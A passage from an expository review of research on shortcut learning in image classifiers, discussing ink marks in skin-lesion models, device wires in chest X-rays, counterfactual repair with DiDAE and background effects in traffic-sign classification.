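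The paper's discussion describes the last result as a lower prediction for identical lesions, but according to its appendix, the generated skin contained no lesions. The experiments therefore showed that ink and body parts change the model's predictions for images of skin without lesions. That they also change its predictions for real lesions is an inference, and ink might matter much less next to an obvious tumour. To confirm the shortcut, researchers could add ink to photographs of lesions with known biopsy results, or remove it, and count how often the prediction changes. Photographs of the same lesion before and after a doctor marked it would avoid any side effects of editing.

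The evidence for a shortcut in chest X-rays is weaker. One of the top words for "abnormal" was "wiring", and the X-rays that scored highest for it showed pacemaker wires and other medical devices. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, but they did not test it by adding or removing wires. Patients with such devices are often ill, so the vector for "wiring" may also represent signs of illness, just as the vector for "red" in Elements partly represented triangles. Comparing X-rays of the same patient taken shortly before and after staff attached monitoring leads would help separate the two, because the illness would be nearly the same in both.

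### Changing an image to change the answer

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image, altered so that a classifier gives a different answer. If a classifier switches from "not blond" to "blond" when an edit changes a man into a woman but leaves the hair dark, it relies on the person's sex. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) generates such images with a method called DiDAE. It encodes an image as a list of numbers, shifts the list along one direction to the limit of the values found in other images, and turns the result back into a picture.

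The counterfactuals can also help repair the classifier. A teacher, either a person or another classifier, decides whether an edit changed the intended cue. If it changed only something else, the edited picture goes into the training data with its original label, and the classifier trains on the enlarged set.

The main experiments use three datasets. In *Square*, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the spurious cue is the brightness of the background. In the celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is sex. In the tissue slides, the task is to detect tumours, and the cue is the hospital, which affects the staining.

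In the first two, the spurious cue matches the label in 98% of the training images. A classifier that uses only the cue would be right on those images, but on only half of a balanced test set. The other 2% are the only training images that show the cue is not the correct rule. A network can easily ignore or memorise them, and there are too few of them for methods that give rare groups more weight. In the tissue slides, the cue matches the label in every training image, so only the teacher can supply information about which cue is intended.

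Bender and colleagues average the classifier's accuracy over the four combinations of label and spurious cue. If this average is $A$, the success of a repair is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}}$$

A gain of 77% would raise a classifier from 51% to about 89%. The table shows the average gains, in per cent, for four ways of making counterfactuals.

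| Method | Square | Faces | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| DiME | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 |

Every method did much worse on real images, and the ranking changed. SCE, an earlier method designed for features in separate parts of an image, was best on *Square* but not on faces or slides. Someone who chose a method by its score on the synthetic images would have chosen the wrong one for faces. The comparison on slides is less certain, because SCE was run only once there and DiDAE's gain had a standard deviation of 10 points over four runs.

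The datasets differed in more than realism. Before the repair, the *Square* classifier relied almost entirely on the background, while the face classifier relied about equally on hair and sex. The training slides contained no exceptions to the spurious correlation, and the slide experiment needed a different image generator.

The accuracies for faces and slides come from 1,000 real images that the classifiers had not seen, so the improvement on real images is verified. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from weaker reliance on the planted cue. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of repair earlier, in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. They found that it also raised accuracy when the cue and the label were unrelated in training, which they attribute to other, unknown cues. Researchers could measure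 the change in reliance directly by comparing accuracy on real images of blond men and blond women before and after the repair.

The teacher in the main experiments was a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. People who need such a method rarely have such a classifier. When the researchers instead judged each direction by eye, the gain in a single run stayed at about 80% for *Square* but fell from 32.7% to 20.9% for faces.

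### Shortcuts in everyday photographs

For everyday objects, DiDAE searched for cues among the 6,144 latents of a published sparse autoencoder. It counted an edit only if the finished picture changed the classifier's answer and the intended latent had moved in the right direction. According to a linear approximation of the classifier, a latent labelled "hertfordshire" changed the answer for 309 images, but only four of these changes passed both tests.

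To test the search, the researchers planted one cue by training only on fireboats with a visible jet of water and lifeboats without one, as judged by one of the latents. The search ranked that latent first. After the repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. This is good evidence from real photographs, because accuracy improved most where reliance on the jet would have caused mistakes. But it was an easy case for the search, since one of the latents defined the cue. Without the planted cue, a classifier for the same two boats scored 99.6 to 100%, which left almost nothing to repair.

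For freight and passenger cars, the researchers did not plant a spurious cue. The search found two cues, graffiti, which earlier work had already reported for freight cars, and rail tracks, which nobody had reported. The evidence for tracks is weak. The edits often recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails, so something else in the picture may have changed the answer. The repair raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, but one group, freight cars with tracks, had only 28 test photographs. One more correct answer there would raise the average by 0.9 points, which is more than the improvement. A convincing test would need many more photographs of both types of car with and without tracks, or edits that change only the rails.

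Natural data sometimes contain enough exceptions to confirm a shortcut. In the 2025 study, Bender and colleagues also used 1,507 images of rat ovarian follicles. The task was to separate an early stage from later ones by the layers of cells around the egg, but size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the images. The other 272 are large early follicles or small later ones. These labelled exceptions let the researchers test for a naturally occurring cue without generating any images. With the four combinations of stage and size weighted equally, a classifier scored 65.9% before the repair and 83.9% afterwards.

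### Traffic signs in the wrong surroundings

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, used realistic computer-generated images to test the common assumption that a good classifier's heatmap should highlight the object and not the background. They made six datasets of 82 German traffic signs, with 500 training and 600 test images per sign. The datasets differ only in background and camera variation. In three of them, each sign appears in its likely surroundings, such as the countryside for a warning about wild animals or a town for one about children. In the other three, the surroundings are random. Each group of three has one dataset with no camera variation (every sign seen from the front), one with medium variation and one with high variation.

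The researchers trained three types of network on each dataset and computed heatmaps with Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model. The table shows the percentage of positive importance that fell on the sign, first for networks trained with random surroundings and then for networks trained with likely surroundings.

| Camera variation | ConvNeXt-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
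| None | 65.9 → 63.3 | 63.7 → 61.9 | 74.2 → 73.1 |
| Medium | 65.4 → 63.3 | 63.6 → 62.5 | 73.6 → 73.0 |
| High | 64.4 → 63.9 | 64.3 → 62.9 | 73.7 → 74.1 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, a correlation between sign and surroundings moved some importance to the background, but never more than 2.6 percentage points. With Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, the shift was in the same direction in seven of nine comparisons and reached 12.8 points. Camera variation had no clear effect, but all the heatmaps were for signs seen from the front, so the experiment could not test whether networks use the background more when a sign is tilted.

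Even with random surroundings, Kernel SHAP assigned about a quarter to a third of the importance to the background. This may be partly because a network has to compare a sign with its background to recognise its outline. For networks trained on signs of only one shape, the share of importance assigned to the sign was 3 to 8 percentage points higher, a larger difference than the correlation made. But these networks also had to distinguish only 25 signs instead of 82, which may have contributed to the difference.

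The accuracy results come closer than heatmaps to measuring reliance on the background, because the researchers tested every network with both likely and random surroundings. Networks trained with likely surroundings lost at most 0.11 percentage points when the surroundings became random. Some of that loss was unrelated to what they had learned about surroundings, since the counterpart of the network with the largest loss, trained with random surroundings, lost 0.05 points on the same images. The signs were clear enough for accuracies above 99%, so the background could add little. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that a classifier is not necessarily bad because a heatmap assigns importance to the background.

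None of these networks was tested on real photographs. The evidence that the generated images are realistic comes from an earlier dataset made with the same software. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) trained a network on generated signs, and it classified 98% of real ones correctly. A network trained on real signs scored only 87 to 89% on the generated ones. They caution that generated images must be much more realistic to predict a network's performance on real images than to train it. Accurate classification of real signs also doesn't show that networks use the surroundings in real photographs as they do in generated images.

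Researchers can test this by swapping backgrounds in real photographs. *Noise or Signal* (2020) did this for ordinary objects and measured how much accuracy fell when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own. For traffic signs, researchers could paste a photographed sign warning of children into a photographed forest. The results on generated images suggest that accuracy would barely fall for clear signs. It might fall more in rain or fog, or when other objects partly hide the sign. Sielemann and colleagues propose adding such conditions to their test images.
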